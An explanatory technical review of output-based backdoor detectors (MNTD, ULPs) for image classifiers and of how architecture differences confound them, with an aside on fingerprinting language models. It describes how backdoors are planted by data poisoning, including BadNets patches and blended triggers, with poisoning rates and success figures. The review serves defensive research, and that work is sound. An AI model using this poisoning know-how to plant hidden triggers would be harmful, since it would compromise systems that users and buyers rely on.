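# Architecture confounds in output-based backdoor detection, and training objectives that remove them

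## How does an output-based backdoor detector work, and how can architecture mislead it?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a neural network, usually during training. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and the network works normally on all other inputs. Backdoor detection tries to find out whether a network has a backdoor before it is deployed.

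In output-based backdoor detection, the defender sends a fixed set of inputs to the network under inspection (the target model) and passes its outputs to a small classifier that scores how likely the network is to be backdoored. But the outputs also depend on the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, so a detector can do well on the architectures in its training examples and no better than chance on others.

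### Backdoors, triggers and what a buyer can see

The usual example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise American road signs on poisoned data. They copied images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The network scored 89.3% on clean images, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the poisoned images, but it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck to it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

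Ordinary testing misses this. A careful buyer checks accuracy on held-out images, but those images don't contain the trigger, so the backdoored network passes.

The trigger need not be a patch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread theirs thinly over the whole picture, mixing a pattern $t$ into an image $x$:

$$x' = \alpha\, t + (1-\alpha)\, x$$

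The patterns tested were a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise. An attacker can keep the blend ratio $\alpha$ small in the poisoned training images, so that nobody reviewing the data notices the pattern, and raise it later when using the backdoor. With 115 poisoned samples in a set of around 600,000 face images, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. This attack is known as Blended, and the patch attack as BadNets. They are the main test cases for the detectors discussed here.

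What a buyer can see of a network depends on how they obtain it. Gu and colleagues considered one customer who outsources training and another who downloads a ready-made network. The first customer specifies the architecture and so knows it. A cloud service returns only outputs, and Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) add in *ARCGEN* that providers often treat a model's internals as intellectual property. A buyer using such a service has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read the probability that the network assigns to each class, but can't see its weights, gradients or architecture. Architecture confounds are a problem for buyers who don't know which architecture the service uses.

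### From shadow models to a score

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the detector that later work uses as its reference point. "Trojan" is another word for backdoor. MNTD treats whole networks as training examples, the way an ordinary classifier treats images.

The defender first needs examples of both kinds, and makes them. These are the shadow models: small-budget networks that the defender trains for the same task as the target, some benign and some with a backdoor. Since nobody knows which trigger the attacker chose, the defender draws triggers at random from a broad recipe. For an image $x$, the poisoned copy $x'$ and its false label $y'$ are

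$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\big((1-\tau)\,t + \tau x\big), \qquad y' = y_t$$

Here $m$ is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger covers the image and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger pattern, $\tau$ is its transparency, and $y_t$ is the class that the trigger should produce. A small mask with $\tau = 0$ gives a BadNets patch. A mask that covers the whole image gives the Blended attack, with $1-\tau$ as the blend ratio.

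In their image experiments, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 benign and 2,048 backdoored shadow models per task. On average, one in five backdoored models had a faint trigger covering the whole picture. The rest had a square trigger, from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, at a random place. The poisoned share of the training data varied between 5% and 50%.

These shadow models perform poorly because the defender has little data. Xu and colleagues allowed the defender 2% of the original training set, and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the benign shadow models reached only 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the attacker's models. The resulting detector still separated backdoored from benign CIFAR-10 networks well, because a shadow model only has to show how a backdoor alters outputs.

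Next, the defender turns each network into a list of numbers. Take $k$ query images $x_1,\dots,x_k$, the same for every model, and a task with $c$ classes. Each query yields $c$ probabilities from shadow model $f_i$, and the defender strings them together:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(X) = \big[\,f_i(x_1)\,\|\,f_i(x_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,f_i(x_k)\,\big] \in \mathbb{R}^{ck}$$

These are the output features. Xu and colleagues used $k = 10$, so a ten-class network is represented by a vector of 100 numbers and a two-class network by a vector of 20. Networks with different internals have vectors of the same length if they have the same classes, which makes the method look independent of architecture.

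A small two-layer classifier, written $\mathrm{META}$ with parameters $\theta$, then maps the vector to a single score. Random queries would make a weak test, since a backdoored network resembles a benign one on most inputs. So the defender optimises the queries $X$ along with the classifier:

$$\min_{X,\;\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\mathrm{META}(\mathcal{R}_i(X);\theta),\, b_i\big)$$

The label $b_i$ is 1 for a backdoored shadow model and 0 for a benign one, $n$ is the number of shadow models, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the score moves towards the wrong label. The queries start as random noise. At each step, the defender computes how the loss would change with each pixel of every query and adjusts the pixels to lower the loss, while the shadow models stay frozen. This requires the shadow models' weights, which the defender has. The target model receives only the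 finished queries, so inspecting it requires only black-box access.

Without query tuning, Xu and colleagues saw AUC (the accuracy measure explained below) fall by as much as 30%. On handwritten digits, the tuned queries concentrated on small local patterns, probably because most of the shadow triggers were small patches. Preparation took about 14 hours for one task, nearly all for training shadow models. Scoring a new target took under three milliseconds.

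The gradient that shapes the queries deserves a closer look, because architecture enters there too. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(x_j)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i(x_j)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the total loss and $J_i(x_j)$ records how the outputs of shadow model $i$ respond to each pixel of query $j$. That response depends on the shadow model's design. The optimisation therefore fits the queries to the architectures in the pool, and nothing in the objective rewards queries that would also work on others.

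In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) proposed a closely related method, ULPs, which also optimises the queries and classifier together. But it reads logits (the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities), passes them to a softmax classifier, and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels in a query. Its shadow models carry patches from a fixed, handmade set. Each detector's shadow models share one architecture and use random dropout, which disables parts of a network at random, as a substitute for architectural variety.

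Kolouri and colleagues suggest that a handful of odd-looking images can reveal a trigger the defender has never seen because each optimised query becomes a collage of many possible triggers. A network that learned to treat some patch as the mark of a class will then respond to part of the collage. They don't prove this intuition, but it fits the local patterns in MNTD's queries.

### What the AUC measures

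A detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a model counts as backdoored. A low cut-off catches more backdoors and raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without settling on a cut-off, researchers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false ones. It has a simple meaning. If $s$ is the score, $f_{\text{bd}}$ a randomly chosen backdoored model and $f_{\text{ben}}$ a randomly chosen benign one, then

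$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr\big(s(f_{\text{bd}}) > s(f_{\text{ben}})\big)$$

with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that every backdoored model outranks every benign one, and 0.5 is chance. With 256 models of each kind there are 65,536 pairs, and an AUC of 0.97 means that the detector puts about 1,970 of them in the wrong order. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector ranks benign models as the more suspicious ones.

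AUC depends only on how a detector's scores rank models, so a detector can have a perfect AUC on each of two architectures even if no single threshold works for both. Suppose that on architecture A, benign models score from 0.1 to 0.2 and backdoored ones from 0.3 to 0.4. On architecture B, benign models score from 0.6 to 0.7 and backdoored ones from 0.8 to 0.9. The AUC on each architecture is 1, but any threshold that catches the backdoored models in A also flags every benign model in B. If we pool equal numbers of all four groups, the AUC falls to 0.75, because every benign model in B scores higher than every backdoored model in A. A buyer who doesn't know a model's architecture faces the pooled problem, so reporting a separate AUC for each architecture can overstate how well the detector would work for that buyer.

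### Datasets and architectures

Research in this area often uses four image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 43 classes of road sign. ImageNet has millions of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Training hundreds of networks on all of ImageNet would take too much computation, so researchers use a subset. Xu and colleagues used dogs versus cats, and Yang and colleagues used ten randomly chosen classes.

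The architectures are mostly convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, with a few transformers.

| Architecture | Design in brief |
|---|---|
| Simple CNN | A shallow convolutional network: two convolutional layers for MNIST, four for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB |
| VGG | A deeper plain stack of small convolutions |
| ResNet18, ResNet-50 | 18 or 50 layers, with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output |
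| SENet18 | A residual network with an extra step that reweights its channels |
| DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 | Within a block, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers |
| GoogLeNet | Convolutions of several sizes side by side |
| MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 | Light designs for phones, with convolution split into cheaper steps |
| EfficientNetB0 | A small network whose layout came from an automated search |
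| ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, ViT-L/32 | Vision transformers, base or large, which cut the image into patches of 16 or 32 pixels a side and relate the patches to one another |

An architecture is seen if at least one shadow model uses it, and unseen otherwise. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments on the three smaller datasets, the seen architectures are Simple CNN, SENet18 and ResNet18, and the unseen ones are MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. On ImageNet, the seen architectures are ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, and the unseen ones include the transformers.

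### Two forms of the architecture confound

An architecture confound occurs when a model's architecture affects its output features and a detector mistakes that effect for the effect of a backdoor or, in a different kind of failure, cannot separate the two.

In the strict form of the confound, architecture determines the backdoor label in the training pool. Suppose every backdoored shadow model is a ResNet and every benign one is a Simple CNN. The joint objective then has an easy solution, which is to learn queries that distinguish ResNets from Simple CNNs. The training loss drops and the detector correctly labels held-out models from the same pool, but it has learned nothing about backdoors. It will flag a benign ResNet and miss a backdoored Simple CNN. A defender could build such a pool by accident, for example by downloading benign networks of many designs and then training all the backdoored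 ones with whichever design takes the least compute to train.

In the looser form, the pool has as many benign models as backdoored ones for each architecture, so recognising the architecture doesn't, on its own, help the classifier guess the label. The problem arises when the target has an architecture that was missing from the pool and produces features unlike any in the training set. The classifier still returns a score, but its training didn't constrain what that score should be.

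Both situations have names in research on generalisation. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes correlation shift from diversity shift in image classification, but the distinction also applies here. Its example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of red and green digits whose colour predicts the label in training, with the relation reversed in the test data. Diversity shift occurs when the test data contain features that were absent from training. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes it as test data from an unseen region of the input space, with the process that generates the data unchanged.

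Ye and colleagues also give each shift a size. Let $p$ be the training distribution, $q$ the test distribution, $y$ the label, and $z$ a feature that does not determine the label. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two distributions and $\mathcal{T}$ the values that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz$$

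Both measures lie between 0 and 1. If $z$ is the architecture itself, the integrals become sums and each confound affects only one measure. When a detector is trained on the pool where all ResNets are backdoored and all Simple CNNs are benign, it can be tested on an equal mix of the two architectures, with half of each backdoored. Neither architecture is new, so $D_{\mathrm{div}} = 0$. Each architecture has probability one half in both distributions, and the probability of each label given the architecture differs by one half between them, so $D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 1\right) = 0.5$. If the test set fully reversed the pairing, $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ would be 1. If the detector is instead trained on a balanced pool of three architectures and tested on a fourth, the two distributions share no architecture, so $D_{\mathrm{div}} = 1$ and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}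 = 0$. Real output features overlap between architectures, so actual cases fall between these extremes.

The distinction matters in practice because a training method that removes the strict confound may do little for the looser one. When Ye and colleagues compared training methods designed for shifted data, most beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. Their analysis also assumes that some features occur in both distributions and predict the label in the same way in each. For backdoor detection, this means that a backdoor must leave some trace in the outputs that looks alike in a ResNet and a vision transformer. Whether such a trace exists is an empirical question.

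Published experiments mostly concern the looser form. Yang and colleagues trained 256 benign and 256 backdoored shadow models for each seen architecture on the smaller datasets, and 64 of each on ImageNet. To test on unfamiliar architectures, Xu and colleagues held out one of six at a time and used 32 benign and 32 backdoored models for each of the other five. Kolouri and colleagues trained each detector on a single architecture, with about half of its models backdoored. A detector could not score well on any of these pools by recognising architecture alone, so if it fails on a new architecture, the reason cannot be that it learned to equate ResNets, for example, with backdoors.

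As a simplification, the output features of a model with architecture $a$ can be written as $\mathcal{R} = u_a + b\,v_a + \varepsilon$, where $u_a$ is the typical output of that architecture, $v_a$ is the change a backdoor makes to it, $b$ is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is variation between individual models. A linear detector with weights $w$ gives the score $w\cdot\mathcal{R}$. The term $w\cdot u_a$ adds the same amount to the score of every model with that architecture. This can make a fixed cut-off fail, as in the example with architectures A and B, but it doesn't change how models within the architecture are ranked, so it doesn't change the AUC there. That AUC falls only if the backdoor's contribution $w\cdot v_a$ shrinks or changes sign, or if the individual variation grows enough to swamp it. For a linear detector, a near-chance AUC on a single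 unseen architecture therefore means that the backdoor changes that architecture's outputs in a different or less distinct way. MNTD's two-layer classifier is not linear, so a large enough offset can also lower its AUC by pushing the features into a region where the score barely responds to them.

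## Why do a network's outputs reveal its architecture?

Training adjusts a network until its outputs on the training images are mostly right. It does not directly constrain the network's other outputs, which depend on its architecture and the details of its training. Two architectures trained on the same photographs will usually classify a clear picture of a dog the same way, but their outputs on a picture of noise may differ widely. MNTD's queries start as noise, and nothing in the optimisation pushes them towards natural images, so the detector compares networks on inputs where training constrains their outputs least.

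### What training leaves open

Many different functions fit the same training set. An architecture's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these functions rather than others. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so a filter that detects a shape in one corner of the image also detects it in the others. A vision transformer has to learn much of this consistency across positions from data. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, makes a network less sensitive to small shifts. Yang and colleagues name differing inductive biases as a source of the architecture effect in backdoor detection, but they don't test this.

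Architectures can also differ in confidence while giving the same answers. Suppose one network produces the logits (2, 1, 0) for an image and another produces (4, 2, 0). Both rank the three classes in the same order, but the first gives its top class a probability of 67% and the second 87%. A detector that uses these probabilities can therefore distinguish the networks even if their accuracy is the same.

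Far from the training data, the design of a network matters even more. In a network built from convolutions and ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), the logits are a piecewise linear function of the input. If we move away from the origin in a direction $d$, the network eventually enters a last linear region, where

$$z(\alpha d) = \alpha A d + b$$

with $A$ and $b$ fixed. As $\alpha$ grows, the class with the largest entry in $Ad$ takes nearly all the probability, so the network becomes almost certain about an input that resembles nothing it was trained on. With tanh activations, which level off at −1 and 1, the logits approach fixed limits and the confidence stops growing. Images have a limited range of pixel values and never reach these extremes, but the example shows how a single design choice can change the answers where there are no data.

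### Reading a network's design from its outputs

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) was the first large test of how much outputs reveal, two years before MNTD. The team trained 10,000 MNIST digit classifiers, drawing the settings of each at random from 18,144 combinations. They discarded those with less than 98% accuracy and added ensembles of otherwise identical networks, for a total of 11,282 models. They trained a second classifier, the metamodel, on 5,000 of these to predict twelve attributes of a model from its outputs on 100 ordinary digit images, then tested it on 1,000 held-out models.

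The table shows accuracy in per cent for eight of the twelve attributes. For each image, the metamodel received only the most likely digit in the first result column, the ranking of all ten digits in the second, and their probabilities in the third. For the last column, Oh and colleagues also optimised the 100 images.

| Attribute | Chance | Top digit | Ranking | Probabilities | Optimised images |
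|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 25.0 | 31.2 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 88.4 |
| Dropout | 50.0 | 56.9 | 93.8 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Max-pooling | 50.0 | 58.8 | 90.8 | 94.9 | 99.5 |
| Filter size | 50.0 | 49.9 | 80.0 | 84.6 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 33.3 | 38.9 | 63.0 | 67.1 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 33.3 | 33.7 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| Training algorithm | 33.3 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
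| Share of data used | 14.3 | 30.7 | 86.6 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 34.9 | 39.5 | 69.7 | 73.4 | 80.1 |

Oh and colleagues drew the settings at random, so the metamodel couldn't predict whether a network used max-pooling from another setting, such as its training algorithm. The experiment is therefore good evidence that individual design choices have their own detectable effects on the outputs.

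A network's top digit reveals little about its architecture, since all of these networks classify nearly every digit correctly. Its ranking of the digits reveals far more. Comparing rankings with probabilities also helps to show how much calibration matters, because multiplying all the logits by a positive constant changes a network's confidence but not its ranking. A metamodel that sees only rankings therefore can't use overall confidence, yet it reaches 69.7% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for one that sees the probabilities. Most of the signal seems to lie in the order of the less likely digits. The activation function is an exception, since seeing the probabilities raises accuracy on it by 17 points. This evidence about calibration is indirect, because neither Oh and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured the calibration of each architecture.

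Another experiment by Oh and colleagues shows most clearly that an unusual input can distinguish networks by architecture even when they almost always agree on real digits. They optimised a single image so that networks with max-pooling would classify it as a 1 and those without as a 0. The image looks like neither digit. A new network's top digit for this image predicted whether it used max-pooling with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for its top digits on 100 ordinary images and 50% for guessing.

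The ImageNet experiments extend the finding to larger networks. They used 19 ready-made classifiers from five families (SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet and DenseNet), holding out one network from each family at a time. The metamodel identified the family correctly 90.4% of the time from outputs on 100 ordinary photographs and 94.8% of the time with 1,000, compared with 20% by chance. Accuracy and size overlapped between families, so the metamodel wasn't simply inferring how good each network was. But every held-out network had at least one closely related network in the training set, and 19 networks is a small sample.

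They also computed small perturbations that make a network misclassify a photograph. Perturbations computed with VGG networks made a VGG network not used to compute them misclassify 96% of images, compared with 57% for a ResNet and 52% for a DenseNet. Without perturbations, these networks misclassified about 30%. The perturbations are computed from gradients, so networks in the same family seem to have more similar gradients than networks in different families. Since MNTD optimises its queries through the gradients of its shadow models, it may also work better on architectures like theirs.

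A network's outputs can still reveal one property when another changes, which is more encouraging for backdoor detection. Oh and colleagues trained the metamodel only on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested it on networks with four. It kept 81% of its advantage over chance in predicting the other attributes. However, all of these networks shared the same basic layout, so the test was much easier than generalizing from convolutional networks to transformers.

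Oh and colleagues also trained their example networks on the same dataset as the target. *DREAM* (2023) drops this requirement and aims for features that reveal a network's attributes whatever dataset it was trained on. A backdoor detector needs nearly the reverse, because the architecture is the signal for *DREAM* but a nuisance for the detector.

### One optimisation method for two signals

The similarity between these experiments and MNTD is no accident. Xu and colleagues describe their query tuning as similar to the technique of Oh and colleagues. Both methods minimise the joint objective given in the previous section, but with different labels for the networks. If the label records whether a network uses max-pooling, the result is a tool for reading architecture. If it records whether the network has a backdoor, the result is MNTD. (Oh and colleagues add up the losses for all twelve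 attributes, and they start from real digits instead of noise.)

Training on backdoor labels optimises for separating backdoored from benign networks, but it doesn't remove other information from the outputs. Queries that separate the two classes may also separate ResNets from VGGs, and the backdoor loss penalises this only if it makes the classifier mislabel shadow models. When every seen architecture has equal numbers of benign and backdoored models, the classifier can learn to handle each architecture's outputs separately and still reach a low loss.

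### What ArcGen's accuracies and plots can show

Yang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that architecture shapes the outputs in their experiments. One is a table of test accuracy for benign models. On GTSRB, accuracy ranges from 92.3% for the Simple CNN to 97.0% for ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, it ranges from 85.4% for EfficientNetB0 to 92.2% for ResNet18. They argue that accuracy differs noticeably for almost every pair of architectures and that this reflects a difference in output distributions.

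Accuracy is a weak proxy for the output differences that matter in backdoor detection. Two networks with different accuracies on the same test set must give different outputs on some images, but accuracy depends only on the top class for ordinary images, which was the least informative output in Oh and colleagues' experiments. A detector can also perform very differently on networks with nearly equal accuracy. On GTSRB, MobileNetV2's accuracy is 96.8%, almost the same as ResNet18's, yet MNTD, trained on ResNet18 but not on MobileNetV2, has an AUC of 0.89 on ResNet18 and 0.57 on MobileNetV2 when detecting BadNets.

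The table also seems to contain an error. It lists MobileNetV2's accuracy on MNIST as 85.6%, while the other five architectures score between 98.9% and 99.4%. The six MNIST figures average 96.9%, but Yang and colleagues elsewhere report an overall accuracy of 99.2% for benign target models. On GTSRB and CIFAR-10, the two values match. They would also match on MNIST if MobileNetV2 scored about 99.4%, and all six architectures would then be within half a percentage point of one another. The ImageNet averages don't match either, so the cause isn't certain, but the largest gap on MNIST is probably not real. On ImageNet, the transformers score about 96%, compared with 78% to 90% for the convolutional networks. The transformers started from pretrained weights, so this gap may not be due to architecture alone.

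The other evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Each point in these plots is a model. In the plots for MNTD and ULPs on GTSRB, models with different architectures occupy different regions. The plots are more direct evidence than accuracy because they are made from the features that the detectors use.

To see what such a plot can show, it helps to know how t-SNE places the points. It first converts distances between the feature vectors $r_i$ into neighbour probabilities:

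$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|r_i-r_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\|r_i-r_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

t-SNE averages $p_{j\mid i}$ and $p_{i\mid j}$ and rescales the result to get a weight $p_{ij}$ for each pair. It then moves the points in the drawing to minimise $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, where $q_{ij}$ measures how close the two points are in the drawing. The width $\sigma_i$ adapts to each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, which is set by the perplexity. As a result, tight and loose clusters can look equally large. Pairs that are far apart have a $p_{ij}$ close to zero and add almost nothing to the sum, so the width of the gap between two clusters means little.

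The plots are therefore good evidence that a model's nearest neighbours tend to share its architecture, but they don't measure how different the architectures are. Yang and colleagues report that the pattern holds for perplexities from 20 to 50, so it is less likely to be an artefact of that setting. t-SNE can also miss information. Oh and colleagues saw clear clusters for tanh activations, dropout and one training algorithm, but concluded that the clusters for other attributes were too complicated to draw in two dimensions, even though the metamodel could predict many of those attributes well.

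A better measure would be the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the architecture of held-out models from these features. ArcGen includes such a classifier, the architecture discriminator, but Yang and colleagues don't report its accuracy. In the simplified model of the previous section, separate clusters show that the typical output $u_a$ varies between architectures. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show whether a backdoor changes the outputs of each architecture in the same way, because that depends on $v_a$.

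### Identifying language models

Recent work on language models shows that outputs can identify a network very precisely, and why they need not reveal its architecture. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the source of new texts 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

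A model can be identified from much less text. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound" and identified the exact model from 40 answers 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Single labels revealed little about digit classifiers because each digit has a correct label. "Name a sound" has no correct answer, so a model's response depends on tendencies left over from training. Accuracy also depended on the choice of questions. With two answers to each of ten questions, it was 81.1% for questions selected to distinguish models and 67.5% for random ones.

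Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that their classifiers detect differences in training data, so the classifiers' accuracy doesn't show that outputs reveal architecture. All the models in the study are transformers. A classifier distinguished the original Llama and Gemma models with 96.5% accuracy. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of both on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above chance (50%). They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's. A classifier distinguished the copies with 98.9% accuracy, even though they had the same architecture and starting weights.

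Other studies fit this pattern. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that Llama models of different sizes write very similarly, while similarity within other families varies. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) distinguished versions of one base model that differed only in LoRA adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared the distributions of one-word answers from 165 models. According to Parikh, this method verified a model's identity with an error rate of 7.3% but assigned models to the right family only 59.5% of the time.

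Holding the data fixed doesn't isolate architecture either. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on the same data and could still tell their texts apart. A difference in size, optimisation settings or random seed was enough. To attribute a signature to architecture, an experiment therefore needs many networks of each design, trained with different seeds, to separate the traits those networks share from the quirks of any one of them. Oh and colleagues' digit classifiers come closest to this.

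In the digit experiments, the metamodel could also predict which share of the training data a network had used, with 90% accuracy. For backdoor detection, Yang and colleagues train shadow and target models on separate parts of each dataset, so the two groups differ in training data as well as architecture. The difference in data can't by itself explain why detection fails on unseen architectures, because it is also present with seen architectures, where MNTD often does well.

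## How badly do detectors fail on architectures they were not trained on?

MNTD's AUC on architectures missing from its training pool has ranged from 0.44, which is below chance (0.5), to 0.92. The result depends on the dataset, the attack and the architectures in the pool, and some of the scores were computed on very few models.

### Early tests looked encouraging

Xu and colleagues ran the first test in their original MNTD study. Their other experiments assumed that the defender knew the target model's architecture. In this one, they held out each of six architectures in turn on the dogs-versus-cats task and used the detector to score 32 target models of the held-out architecture.

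| Held-out architecture | AUC | Close relative in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.81 | ResNet-50 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.84 | ResNet-18 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.90 | DenseNet-169 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.82 | DenseNet-121 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.88 | None |
| GoogLeNet | 0.86 | None |

Xu and colleagues concluded that MNTD transfers well to new architectures, and they expected more shadow models to improve the scores. (They put the total at 640 shadow models, but 64 for each of five architectures makes 320.)

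Each AUC comes from 16 benign and 16 backdoored targets, which is a small sample. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUC of $A$, with $n_1$ backdoored and $n_0$ benign models, is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ is the estimated chance that two random backdoored models both outscore the same benign one, and $Q_2$ is the estimated chance that one backdoored model outscores two random benign ones. With 16 models of each kind and an AUC of 0.85, the standard error is 0.07, so the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.99 (a 95% interval).

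All six scores are clearly above chance. The gap between the best and worst architectures is 0.09, well within the noise, so their order is weak evidence of real differences. The average is 0.85, with a margin of about ±0.06 if we treat the six errors as independent. Having a closely related architecture in the pool didn't visibly help. The two architectures without one averaged 0.87, and the other four averaged 0.84.

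The bigger problem is that Xu and colleagues don't report a baseline, which would be how well MNTD does on dogs versus cats when the target's architecture is in the pool. The test shows that the detector keeps some ability on new architectures, but not how much it loses. The test was also easy in one respect, because the target models' backdoors were generated by the same random procedure as the shadow models' backdoors.

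Kolouri and colleagues tested ULPs on unfamiliar architectures using GTSRB. They trained one detector on a fixed VGG-like design and another on a fixed ResNet-like design. They tested both on 600 VGG-like networks with random depth, numbers of filters and numbers of fully connected units, and 400 ResNet-like networks with random depth and numbers of filters. Half of each set had backdoors. The detectors still worked on random variants of their own design and also worked on the other family, "albeit with some sensitivity loss". They advised training on the same type of architecture as the target. They plotted the results as curves without giving AUCs, so the size of the loss is hard to determine.

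Later surveys mostly dropped the caveat. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) said that MNTD appeared able to detect attacks on architectures outside its training pool, and that ULPs seemed to generalise well across architectures. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also credited ULPs with generalising to new architectures, and contrasted them with MNTD, which needs a fixed-length feature vector. That contrast is mistaken, because the main version of ULPs also concatenates the outputs into a fixed-length vector. A reader of this literature in 2021 would reasonably have thought the problem was minor.

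### A larger test gave much worse results

Yang and colleagues retrained both detectors on pools of three architectures and tested them on those three and on others. They had an interest in the outcome because they were proposing a rival method, but their experiment has the baseline that the earlier one lacked. The table averages the detectors' AUCs over the seen and unseen architectures.

| Dataset | Attack | MNTD, seen | MNTD, unseen | ULPs, seen | ULPs, unseen |
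|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | BadNets | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| GTSRB | Blended | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| MNIST | BadNets | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| MNIST | Blended | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet | Blended | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

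Detection performance drops most on GTSRB. Against BadNets, MNTD scores between 0.87 and 0.97 on the three seen architectures, but only between 0.52 and 0.57 on the three unseen ones, which include MobileNetV2. The unseen scores are close to chance. Sampling error can't explain a drop this large, because the margin on a score near 0.5 would be about ±0.10 even with only 64 models of each kind.

On MNIST, the drop in detection performance varies across unseen architectures. When detecting BadNets, MNTD scores 0.80 to 0.88 on the architectures it was trained on. Among those it was not trained on, it scores 0.82 on ShuffleNetV2, but only 0.61 on MobileNetV2 and 0.58 on EfficientNetB0.

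On CIFAR-10, MNTD does badly even on seen architectures, scoring about 0.7 against BadNets. Xu and colleagues reported 0.92 against patch triggers on the same dataset, using thousands of shadow models and a single known architecture. So unseen architectures explain only part of the gap between MNTD's published CIFAR-10 performance and its near-chance scores in this test.

ULPs show the same pattern more strongly. On GTSRB, Kolouri and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.96 for a ResNet-like design when the detector was trained on that design alone. In the later test, ULPs have an AUC of 0.64 on ResNet18 against BadNets, although ResNet18 is in the training pool. Possible reasons are that the detector has to handle three architectures at once and that its shadow models carry random triggers instead of a small handmade set. On ImageNet, ULPs barely work on any architecture, so comparing seen and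 unseen ones is not very informative.

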